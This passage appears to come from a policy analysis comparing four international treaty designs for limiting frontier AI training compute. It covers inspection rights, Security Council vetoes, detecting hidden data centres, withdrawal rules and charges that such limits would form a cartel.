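| Extended agency | Inspectors may enter if the Council has already ordered it. *They may never find a small site.* | Inspectors may enter under the treaty, but a veto can block Council penalties. *The government would probably claim a security exemption.* | The treaty right of entry ends. *Some duties survive if the Council's resolution covers all states.* |
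| Standing inspectorate | Inspectors may enter after a new Council vote. *They get one if no permanent member protects the host.* | The permanent member can veto the inspection. | There is no membership to give up. *The body continues without access to the leading power.* |
| Endorsed pact | The host has no duty unless the Council adds one. *The two powers could probably win that vote together.* | The other power may demand entry. *Its main remedy is to stop complying itself.* | Mutual inspections end. *The endorsement has little effect.* |
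| Chip coalition | Inspectors have no right of entry, but members can deny chips. *The site keeps running on the chips it has.* | Foreign inspectors are already in declared sites, but the accused government can block inspections of others. | The state must give notice and give up its chips. *A great power would probably keep them.* |

### Why a hidden site is hard to reach

Suppose that the hidden site has 5,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. It performs

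5,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second.

It would pass the coalition's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six days and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 19 months.

Inspectors would first have to find the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones, such as the site in the example, which is half that size. The paper also estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced AI chips have no known owner.

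Tracking new chips is easier, because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only at the start of an agreement. Export controls alone do not provide this tracking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries and block access through cloud services, but do not give them the means to do so.

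If intelligence agencies found the site, the extended agency would probably get in fastest. A Council order would already require the host to admit the agency's inspectors, so the permanent members would need to agree again only if the host refused. The standing inspectorate would have to wait for a vote, though its reserve could then leave within days or weeks.

The endorsed pact would have no inspectors trained to work abroad unless the two governments lent theirs. The chip coalition could offer chips to the host state in exchange for access, but a state that already had enough for its project could decline.

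### Why a great power can protect its companies

A government that wants to follow the rules can use domestic law to stop its own company. The designs differ when the government protects the company, for example because its armed forces want the model.

Inspectors from the extended agency would have a right to enter, but an American president could still turn them away if Congress had passed an exemption like the one in the chemical weapons law. The agency could then declare the United States in breach by majority vote, and members could respond by limiting cooperation, but an American veto would block Council sanctions. The standing inspectorate would have no right to enter without American consent.

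Under the endorsed pact, China could demand to see the site. If the United States refused, China could suspend American inspections in return, which would leave both sides knowing less. The two governments might also settle the matter privately, and other states would have no right to the evidence.

The chip coalition would be strongest at declared data centres, where Chinese inspectors would already be present, and much weaker at an undeclared American site. A challenge inspection there would need the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States could block it. The draft places oversight outside the Security Council but gives two countries a veto over inspections of themselves.

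Founders could remove this flaw by adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Without that change, China could act alone on its own intelligence, since the draft does not require approval before a Protective Action. But a strike on an American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a threat to launch one would not be credible.

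### Why a leading member can leave

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment handle withdrawal. When a leading member leaves, the whole agreement can fail. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, and two years later the treaty lapsed for every party.

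Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement. Builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. The draft's 12-month period would give the remaining members longer to check that a departing state had disabled its chips. Which period is safer depends on whether members fear each other or an outsider more.

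Neither period would stop a great power determined to leave. Finke expects that if no member can remotely shut down another's chips, the great powers will comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that has decided to withdraw has already accepted much of the damage to its reputation.

An American withdrawal would hurt the chip coalition most. American companies design most AI chips, so without the United States the coalition would lose much of its influence over non-members. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips. Such switches would strongly discourage withdrawal, but governments would probably refuse to put them in computers that their armed forces rely on.

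Under the extended agency, unlike the others, a power that left the treaty could still be bound, as a UN member, by the same basic duties, provided the Council had addressed its order to all states and not only to those outside the treaty. The departing power could not repeal the resolution alone, but its veto would protect it from penalties. Other states could accuse it of breaking the law but could do little about it. A permanent member that foresaw this might insist on an exemption before voting for the resolution.

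A Security Council resolution might achieve little even if it stays in force after a state leaves the related agreement. Resolution 2231 remained in force after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, but it did not bring the United States back.

### The charge that it would be a cartel

Two governments whose companies lead the AI industry would write limits and then have the Council impose them on everyone else. Other states could see this as a cartel protecting its market.

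Other countries already depend heavily on China and the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which the two together host 49 cloud regions with AI chips, against 52 in the rest of the world. Gomes is criticizing restrictions on downloadable models, not a treaty, but his concern that such limits deepen dependence on foreign providers applies here too.

Supporters can reply that a cartel restricts others for its members' profit, whereas a limit on training would cost American and Chinese companies the most. This reply is good if inspectors check those two countries first and under the same rules. It would be easiest to make for the extended agency, because other states would help write the treaty and have votes in the agency, and hardest for the endorsed pact, because most states would first see the terms when the Council voted on them.

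The reply is also incomplete for the chip coalition. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the coalition's 10<sup>24</sup> limit, and they could keep using those models. A company in Brazil or India could not train an equivalent model. It could download the public ones, but today's leaders would keep control of the best private models. Founders could reduce this advantage by requiring the leaders to share access to their existing models at cost.

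### The charge that development would move elsewhere

A coalition that does not include every state could also push AI work into places inspectors cannot see. Gomes points to smuggling under the existing chip controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At the price Scher and colleagues use, that would buy about 5,000 H100s, as many as the hidden data centre in the example has.

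Smugglers would find it much harder to supply a site with 100,000 chips, and the site would also need as much power as a small city. Members can also make lawful development more attractive. Gomes expects more developers to stay within reach of auditors if they can use subsidized cloud computing that inspectors monitor. Similarly, states that join the chip coalition can keep buying chips.

These replies are convincing for the first few years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also cite research that found that the computing needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 5,000 chips could do work that takes 135,000 today. The coalition would have to slow the research behind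 this trend or bring in most of the remaining states before small sites became dangerous.
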